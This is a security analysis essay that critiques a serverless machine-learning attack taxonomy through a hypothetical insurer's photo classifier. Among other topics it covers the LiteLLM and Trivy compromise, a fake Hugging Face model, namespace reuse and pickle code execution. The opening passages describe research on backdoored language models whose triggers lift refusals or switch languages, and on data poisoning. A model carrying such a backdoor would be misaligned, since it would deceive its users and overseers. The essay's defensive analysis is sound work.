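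The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In another experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely caused the switch, so a tester would be unlikely to find the backdoor by chance. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

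The experiments measure gibberish output, which is easy to detect but of little use to a fraudster, and they start with the poisoned documents already in the training data. The figure of 250 also isn't a threshold for photographs. Still, the result suggests that the insurer shouldn't count on diluting the garage's pictures by collecting more clean ones. The garage also doesn't need to know anything about the model or the code, although the taxonomy's table lists training data poisoning as white-box.

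### Code in a model file and triggers in its weights

A malicious model file may run code as soon as the insurer loads it. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which can store instructions as well as numbers. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that storing instructions is an intended feature that attackers misuse. In the insurer's function, the code would run during initialisation and could use the execution role's credentials, even if the model classified every photograph correctly.

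A backdoored model's file can contain only ordinary-looking weights and no malicious code, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. The weights can make a classifier give a wrong answer when the trigger appears in its input, though they can't open a network connection or read a storage bucket.

These attacks need different defences. Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX files store a model's weights, and in some cases its architecture, without executable code. Using these formats prevents attacks that run code when a model is loaded. An insurer that converts a pickle file itself should do so in a sandbox, because loading the original can run the code. Conversion preserves any backdoor the model has learned. To reduce that risk, the insurer has to rely on the publisher, test for triggers, or retrain the model, which may weaken the backdoor.

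Loading a model file in a safe format can still be dangerous if the software that reads it has flaws. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could use model files to exploit flaws in several AI libraries. NVIDIA and Salesforce rated the flaws in their libraries as high severity and released fixes.

### Fake and hijacked models

In May 2026, a fake model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script ran dummy code that looked like a model loading, then silently fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. That command led to a Windows program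 that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the malware on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed the repository. By then the repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, gained in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker inflated these numbers. Part of its evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following two predictable patterns. HiddenLayer doesn't report how many people ran the script or lost anything. It also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with nearly identical malicious scripts.

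The malware wouldn't have worked inside the insurer's Lambda function, because Lambda runs Linux and the attack relied on Windows. But a developer who tried the model on a Windows laptop could have lost the credentials used to manage the insurer's cloud account.

An attacker may also be able to take over a real model's name. Hugging Face identifies models by author and name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model at the old address. If the author moved the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects old requests to the new location, so users notice no interruption. The redirection stops when someone registers the old account name, and the same requests then fetch the new owner's model.

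Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names of models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. Under those names, they uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. When they deployed these models, both platforms ran the code, which gave them access to the machines behind the inference endpoints. On Vertex AI, that access was limited to a dedicated container.

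This was a demonstration, and the researchers don't report finding a real attacker who had used the method. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

The insurer avoids this problem by keeping a copy of the model in its own bucket. A function that instead downloaded a public model by name during each cold start could fetch the attacker's version the next time Lambda created an environment, even if the developers hadn't deployed anything for months.

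### The LiteLLM compromise

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names similar to those of popular packages. Attackers can also use dependency confusion, publishing a package under the same name as a company's private one and hoping the company's installer picks the public copy. In March 2026, attackers instead put malware into the real LiteLLM package, the popular AI gateway software from the cooldown experiments.

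The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token by exploiting a badly configured automated process in the Trivy project. On 19 March, the group used the token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags for the component that runs Trivy inside build pipelines. A tag is a label that a project can move from one piece of code to another, so pipelines that requested the same version as before ran the attackers' code, which had access to the pipelines' secrets.

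LiteLLM believes the attack on its package started with Trivy, which its pipeline used (*Security Update*, 2026). On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

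LiteLLM version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python reads whenever it starts. The code could therefore run even if no program imported LiteLLM, as Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) warned its users in *Security Alert* (2026).

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer period is more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. At the package's average rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had taken the newest version.

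PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations weren't pinned to a specific version and so took the newest one automatically. One busy pipeline can download a package many times, so the number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM reports how many credentials the attackers stole or what they did with them. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to assume that any machine or build job that installed the compromised versions exposed all its credentials. On 27 March, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

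Suppose the insurer's letter-reading function used LiteLLM to send letters to a hosted model. If the pipeline had rebuilt the function during the attack without pinning LiteLLM's version, the malware could have stolen the pipeline's credentials. If the function was deployed as a container image, the malware could then have stolen the execution role's credentials each time Python started. The insurer might not have known that it used LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it automatically.

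A function built on 23 March would have been safe, because Lambda runs the packaged copy and doesn't check for newer libraries. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was also unaffected because it pins its dependencies. PyPI recommends waiting, for example for three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, because PyPI quarantined each within four hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them leaves known flaws unpatched.

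### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the insurer records the hash of each library it has tested, its installer can reject any file whose hash differs. A matching hash shows that the file is the same as the one recorded, but not that it is safe. If the insurer had recorded its hashes during the LiteLLM attack, it would have listed the malicious version as the correct one.

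The fake model on Hugging Face shows another limit of checking hashes. Its script fetched its command from an outside website, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing the file or its hash.

Container images have the same problem. A developer usually requests an image by a tag, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's registry account can attach that tag to a malicious image. The insurer's next build would then use the malicious image. Requesting the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, prevents a later swap but doesn't help if the image was already malicious when the insurer chose it.

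A digital signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed a particular file. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, so a user can detect an image from somebody else. But an attacker who steals the key, or adds code before signing, gets a valid signature.

Provenance records describe how a publisher made a file. PyPI's version, an attestation, identifies the process that published a release. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations, a missing one could have warned users, because the attacker skipped the usual process. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which supports attestations and replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. An attestation would still have been accurate if an attacker had changed LiteLLM's source code and let the normal process publish it.

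After the attack, LiteLLM audited its earlier releases. It calculated each file's hash, searched the file for traces of the known malware, and compared its contents with the public source code. The comparison was important because the source code was clean throughout, so anyone who reviewed only the source would have missed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) describes this mismatch between source code and published packages as a general warning sign. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that it had found no sign of compromise in its last 20 versions and that an outside company had reviewed the result.

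None of these checks would reveal the yellow sticker. The insurer could train its classifier on the garage's doctored pictures, sign the finished file and keep an accurate record of every step. The checks would pass because the file is the insurer's own model.

### What serverless deployment changes

Pathade and colleagues point out that a shared layer can spread one compromise to many functions. Suppose the insurer's letter-reading and payment functions share a layer that contains a logging library. Malicious code in that library runs with each function's role, so the attacker can read letters through one function and send money through the other, even if the insurer has separated those permissions.

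Each function uses a fixed version of a layer, so a malicious new version reaches a function only when someone updates that function's configuration. A pipeline that updates every function whenever a new layer version appears removes this protection.

Short-lived environments also make it harder to find out what an attacker took. When Lambda discards an environment, its memory and temporary disk disappear, along with any stolen data the malware had collected there. The insurer can still check the stored package or image for a malicious library. But it can find out where the library sent data only if it had turned on network logging before the attack and kept the logs outside the function.

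Recovery is in some respects easier for a serverless function than for an ordinary server, where malware may have changed files all over the disk. HiddenLayer advises victims of the fake model to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it. The insurer can do the equivalent by rebuilding the function from trusted parts and switching to the new version, as it would to remove code planted in a warm environment. The rebuild has to use pinned, checked versions of those parts, since a pipeline that fetches the latest versions could install the malware again.

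Rebuilding the image doesn't revoke stolen credentials. The execution role's credentials expire on their own, but the insurer has to replace database passwords and other long-lived keys itself. It also has to check the build system, because an attacker who still controls the pipeline can infect the new image.

Rebuilding the function does not remove a poisoned model either, because the new function loads the same file from the same bucket. The insurer would have to find and remove the garage's photographs and retrain the classifier, or go back to a model trained before the garage sent any.

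## Do the categories hold up?

A security team can use a taxonomy to check that it hasn't overlooked an attack, to decide which attacks to defend against first, or to count past incidents by type. Finding gaps requires a table with a place for every attack. Counting incidents also requires that each attack have only one place, and that analysts working separately choose the same one. Otherwise one company could record a poisoned library as a function attack and another as a supply-chain attack, and their figures wouldn't be comparable.

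Extraction through the endpoint meets all three requirements. The attacker wants the model, needs only the endpoint, and takes something the insurer wanted to keep secret. Several other attacks in the table fail at least one requirement.

### Function or supply chain?

The insurer's pipeline downloads an image library from PyPI and a pre-trained model from a public hub. The table lists tampering with the library under functions, as dependency poisoning, but lists tampering with the model under the supply chain. In both cases the insurer has built a stranger's file into the service, and it would take similar precautions against both attacks, such as pinning a version it has already checked.

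The categories overlap because functions, models and infrastructure are parts of a running service, while the supply chain is how those parts reach it. For example, a poisoned library arrives through the supply chain and then acts on the function, so it fits both categories.

Pathade and colleagues categorize some attacks inconsistently. Their abstract lists malicious layers and backdoored libraries as supply-chain risks, but the body discusses both under function-level attacks. The introduction describes event injection under the heading "Model-Specific Threats", while the table puts it under infrastructure. The introduction also puts privilege escalation under IAM complexity instead of infrastructure. The heading above event injection may be an editing mistake. Even so, if classifications vary within a single paper, independent analysts would probably disagree too unless they had clearer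 rules.

Other researchers divide the categories differently. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts attack targets into five layers. It puts libraries in the data layer with models, datasets and passwords, but puts containers in the software layer. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has one category, "AI Supply Chain Compromise", for tampered software packages, training data, models and container images.

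Either of two rules would give each attack a single surface. The first puts everything an attacker corrupts before deployment under the supply chain. Dependency poisoning and training data poisoning would move there, leaving five rows in that category and three in each of the others. The second classifies each attack by the part of the running service it affects, which would leave six rows for functions, five for models, three for infrastructure and none for the supply chain. The first rule seems more useful to the insurer, because whoever checks its downloads could find all the relevant attacks in one place.

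### Knowledge and position

The taxonomy's access levels mostly measure how much an attacker knows, but many attacks depend more on what the attacker can reach or change through their relationship to the service. For example, a partner garage can corrupt the insurer's training data without knowing anything about the model.

| Position | Example | What the attacker can do without knowing the model |
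|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Anyone who can call the endpoint | Send photographs and study the replies |
| Fellow tenant | Another AWS customer on the same machine | Measure or overload the shared hardware |
| Credential holder | A thief with the contractor's access key | Replace the classifier's code |
| Supplier | A partner garage or the publisher of a library | Corrupt the material from which the insurer builds the service |

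Training data poisoning shows why the difference matters. The table lists it as white-box, but *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases and marks both black-box. In one, researchers added malicious examples, at a rate of 8%, to the training data of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The other is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from conversations with the public. An attacker needed only a Twitter account to corrupt it.

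The white-box label makes even less sense for cross-tenant side channels. Pathade and colleagues report using them to infer a model's number of layers and its activation functions (the calculations that determine each neuron's output), which a white-box attacker would already know. In the attack on Cloud Run, the attacker had to know which published cryptographic library the victim used, but nothing about a model. In the attack on a confidential virtual machine, the attacker had a copy of the model, but also controlled the host. These attacks require very different knowledge, but in each one the attacker must be able to observe the victim's machine from within.

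The other two white-box rows have similar problems. A claimant who sends a corrupt file may get back another claimant's photograph, left in a reused environment, without seeing the function's code. The attackers who tampered with Trivy ran their code inside other companies' build pipelines without knowing anything about those companies' models.

Pathade and colleagues may use "white-box" partly to mean that the attacker has got inside the system, since their definition mentions insiders and supply-chain attacks. A malicious container image should then also be white-box, but they mark it "N/A" in the table. Poisoned pre-trained models are "N/A" too, dependency poisoning is gray-box and CI/CD pipeline injection is white-box. All four attacks involve tampering with something the insurer uses to build its service, but they have three different labels.

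The access label "not applicable" doesn't really fit someone who publishes a poisoned model, either, because they need an account on a hub and a name or description that persuades people to download the file. "Supplier" describes that position well, and it also suits the publisher of a malicious library or container image.

These labels could lead a team to defend against the wrong attacks first. Suppose the insurer starts with the black-box rows because more people can carry out those attacks. It would leave leaks between claimants and poisoned training photographs until last, even though an ordinary claimant could cause a leak and any partner garage could supply the photographs.

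Black-box access also covers both using a model's interface directly and reaching the model through a product, and the two are worth separating. MITRE has a category for each and describes the second in *AI-Enabled Product or Service*. Pathade and colleagues would classify both as black-box, but the difference matters to the insurer, whose app hides the probabilities that the endpoint returns.

Analysts who agree on the facts may still disagree about the labels, because researchers define the labels differently. For example, an outsider may have heard that the insurer adapted ResNet-50. Pathade and colleagues would call this gray-box access, and so would NIST, whose examples include an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Siva Kumar and colleagues require knowledge of the algorithm or access to the source code for a white-box attack, so someone reading them literally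 would call the outsider's access white-box.

The garage is even harder to classify. NIST would record its minimal knowledge separately from its control over some of the training data. Foundjem and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and has enough access to the data or model to manipulate training. The garage can influence training but doesn't know the architecture, so it meets only half of that definition.

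### Denial of wallet and paid misuse

A concurrency cap can turn denial of wallet into denial of service without any change in the attack. The impact depends on the victim's settings as well as the attack, so a single entry in the impact column can't cover both outcomes.

It is also unclear which row applies. Resource exhaustion is the nearest match, but Pathade and colleagues also describe inputs designed to increase costs as adversarial inputs, and the table lists the impact of adversarial inputs as integrity.

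Siva Kumar and colleagues define availability as an assurance that authorised parties can access the system. By that definition, a flood that the platform absorbs doesn't affect availability.

MITRE separates "Denial of AI Service", "Cost Harvesting" and resource hijacking (which would include LLMjacking) by the attacker's aim. Pathade and colleagues would have to put all three in one row.

This gives paid misuse a clear place only if the analyst knows the attacker's motive. A bill for 200,000 requests looks the same whether the attacker wanted the answers or wanted the victim to pay for them. Adding "cost" to the list of impacts would avoid the problem, because an analyst can see the financial loss from the bill without knowing the motive.

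### Is privacy a separate kind of harm?

Membership inference is the only attack in the table with an impact on privacy. But the paper's definitions of privacy and confidentiality overlap. Its examples of confidentiality breaches include extracting training data, and its examples of privacy violations include reconstructing sensitive training data, so an analyst could put the same attack in either category. The table has no row for such an attack, so this problem would arise only if an analyst added one.

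Confidentiality and privacy can reasonably be separate categories. A rival who copies the classifier harms the insurer, while a stranger who learns that a claimant was in a set of suspected fraud cases harms the claimant. But if the privacy category covers harm to the people whose data the service handles, it should also include the leak of a claimant's photograph left in a reused environment, which the table lists under confidentiality.

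NIST puts both kinds of secret, including the model's parameters, under "privacy" and notes that this is usual in research on attacks against machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues put both under "confidentiality". Either choice is easier to apply than the table's division. The insurer could still record whose information leaked, which would help it decide whom to tell.

### Attacks with several stages

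An analyst can break a long attack into stages and give each stage its own row, as with the rival who copies the classifier and then fools the original. This works less well when the table lacks rows for some stages. It has no row for staying inside a system, which the paper's backdoored library does, and none for most stages of the November 2025 intrusion.

Separate rows also hide how one attack affects another. Wang and Luan note that a successful extraction can help an attacker reconstruct training data. They also cite research in which planting a backdoor in a model made it harder to extract afterwards. Listing all 182 ordered pairs of the fourteen attacks would be impractical, but a short list of common sequences would be manageable and could start with the paper's own scenarios.

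### The case for a short table

Pathade and colleagues could reply that the table is only a summary, in which each row gives the least access an attacker usually needs and the first harm they cause. A team can work through 14 rows in one meeting. For finding gaps, it also hardly matters whether a poisoned library appears under functions or the supply chain, as long as the table includes it.

There is some evidence that companies will use a short list. The 2019 taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues has 11 attack types. They tested it with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments, and revised it in response. Microsoft then gave all its engineers who build machine-learning systems a guide for identifying threats before deployment. Some of the taxonomy's authors work at Microsoft, so this isn't an independent assessment, and they don't report whether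 the guide prevented any attacks.

Pathade and colleagues don't describe a similar test of their table. They report that most organisations in the trial of their defence began with the "highest-risk areas" identified in the taxonomy, and that 82% started by checking model files and libraries. But the table doesn't rank attacks by risk, so the organisations must have got their priorities from somewhere else.

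Reading "impact" as the first harm an attack causes makes the table more consistent. Someone who plants code in a library violates integrity before they steal anything, so dependency poisoning belongs under integrity even if the attacker wants data. This reading also helps explain why eight of the 14 rows list integrity. But it can hide the harm that matters most. The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM wanted credentials, and a team looking only for threats to confidentiality would skip the row that describes that attack.

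If Pathade and colleagues listed the minimum access each attack needs, readers would learn little from the access column about who could carry it out. Each of the four white-box rows has an example in which the attacker had much less than complete knowledge. Relabelling those rows to match would leave no white-box attacks in the table, and most of its rows would be black-box. Replacing access with the attacker's position would give a team more useful information without making the table longer.

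### How other taxonomies divide the field

NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" only to describe how much the attacker knows. The six attacker capabilities it lists include sending queries and controlling the training data, the model or the source code.

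NIST also considers whether an attacker can choose the labels on training examples, a distinction that would help the insurer. The dishonest garage supplies both the photographs and their labels. If the insurer's own assessors labelled the photographs, the garage would have to attempt clean-label poisoning, altering the photographs without control over their labels.

An attack can appear under more than one goal in NIST's taxonomy. Clean-label poisoning appears under availability and integrity, and for generative AI, prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Listing every goal is more realistic than choosing a single impact, but anyone who adds up the number of attacks in each category will count some more than once.

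NIST's index isn't entirely consistent either. Clean-label poisoning keeps the same reference number in both places, while model poisoning has three numbers, under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. A supply chain is a route rather than a goal, so NIST mixes kinds of category much as Pathade and colleagues do. NIST also leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so privilege escalation through a cloud function falls outside its scope. The serverless table includes such attacks alongside attacks on models, which is one of its main advantages.

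MITRE's ATLAS is better suited to attacks with several stages. Its 16 tactics are goals an attacker may have during an attack, such as gaining initial access, escalating privileges or stealing data, and it lists techniques under each one. An analyst could record the November intruder's stolen key as "Valid Accounts" and then follow the attack through discovery, privilege escalation and the later stages.

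Some attacks fit more than one ATLAS category. The garage's doctored photographs could count as "Training Data Poisoning", as the data branch of "AI Supply Chain Compromise" or as "Poison AI Model", which includes training a model on poisoned data. An analyst would need to know which combination of these categories other analysts use before comparing counts.

ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity rating, which the serverless table lacks. It rates model extraction "realized" but cost harvesting only "feasible". The second rating looks out of date, because CrowdStrike has reported cost harvesting in real attacks. Even a rough rating would help the insurer see which rows describe known incidents and which describe laboratory demonstrations.

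Even a large catalogue like ATLAS can miss threats. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report that ATLAS didn't cover several of them, including attacks that steal models through commercial language model interfaces. They used a language model to extract information from the papers, so their list may contain mistakes.

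The 2019 taxonomy comes closest to recording the attacker's position. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues note whether the attacker violates the usual technical limits on access. The attacker does so in four of the 11 attacks, including supply-chain attacks, but not in the other seven, which include poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. This distinction helps defenders because a login check won't stop someone who is entitled to log in.

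They also allow an attack to have more than one impact. Reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a model do a task its owner never intended, affects both integrity and availability. But they list poisoning only under integrity, even when the attacker wants to make the whole system useless. NIST puts that kind of poisoning under availability, so two analysts could follow respected taxonomies and classify the same attack differently.

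Wang and Luan use just four categories, based on how an attack moves between data and models. Poisoning goes from data to model, membership inference from model to data, and extraction from one model to another. Attacks that recover encrypted data or remove watermarks go from data to data. The scheme makes it easy to see how the result of one attack can be used in another, but it has no obvious place for attacks that steal credentials or run up a large bill.

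A claimant's doctored photograph is also difficult to place in Wang and Luan's scheme. They say they don't emphasise classical adversarial attacks because other surveys cover them. They classify jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules, as "data to model", but they label creating adversarial examples from an extracted model as "data to data".

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has adapted its 2017 list of ten web application risks to serverless applications. Most entries are weaknesses, such as broken authentication or components with known vulnerabilities, so a developer can look for them before an attack. The list is useful for the insurer's functions and events, but it wasn't designed for attacks on models, such as extraction.

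### Three attacks reclassified

Recording knowledge and position separately, and allowing more than one impact, changes the entries for three of the disputed attacks:

| Attack | Original entry | Knowledge needed | Position needed | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Model, white-box, integrity | None about the model | Supplier of training data | Integrity, and availability if the model becomes useless |
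| Cross-tenant side channel | Infrastructure, white-box, confidentiality | Varies, but often which public software the victim runs | Fellow tenant on the same machine | Confidentiality, and integrity if a stolen key allows forged signatures |
| Denial of wallet | None | None | Anonymous user | Cost, and availability if requests reach a cap |

The new entries are more useful for choosing defences. The insurer can see that any garage supplying photographs could poison the classifier, so it should have its own staff check the labels. A dedicated machine would remove the fellow tenant but do nothing about the other two attacks. The insurer can also see from the entry for denial of wallet that a spending cap may stop claimants from using the service.

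But position can also be ambiguous. A partner garage sends photographs to the service, holds a login and supplies training data, so it has three positions at once. Analysts would need a rule, such as recording only the position that the attack uses. They would then record "supplier" for the doctored training photographs and "credential holder" for a photograph uploaded under another customer's claim number.

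The larger drawback is complexity. Excluding "N/A", the original table allows 48 combinations of four surfaces, three access levels and four impacts. The new version has four surfaces, three levels of knowledge and four positions. If an attack can affect one or more of confidentiality, integrity, availability and cost, there are 15 possible sets of impacts and 720 combinations in total.

More detail also gives analysts more chances to disagree. Suppose two analysts agree on each decision 90% of the time. With the original three columns, their entries would be identical about 73% of the time (0.9³). The new version requires seven decisions because each of the four impacts needs its own yes or no. Their entries would then be identical only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). But many of those disagreements would be minor. Two analysts who differ only over whether a flood affects availability would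 still agree on who could send it and who would pay the bill.
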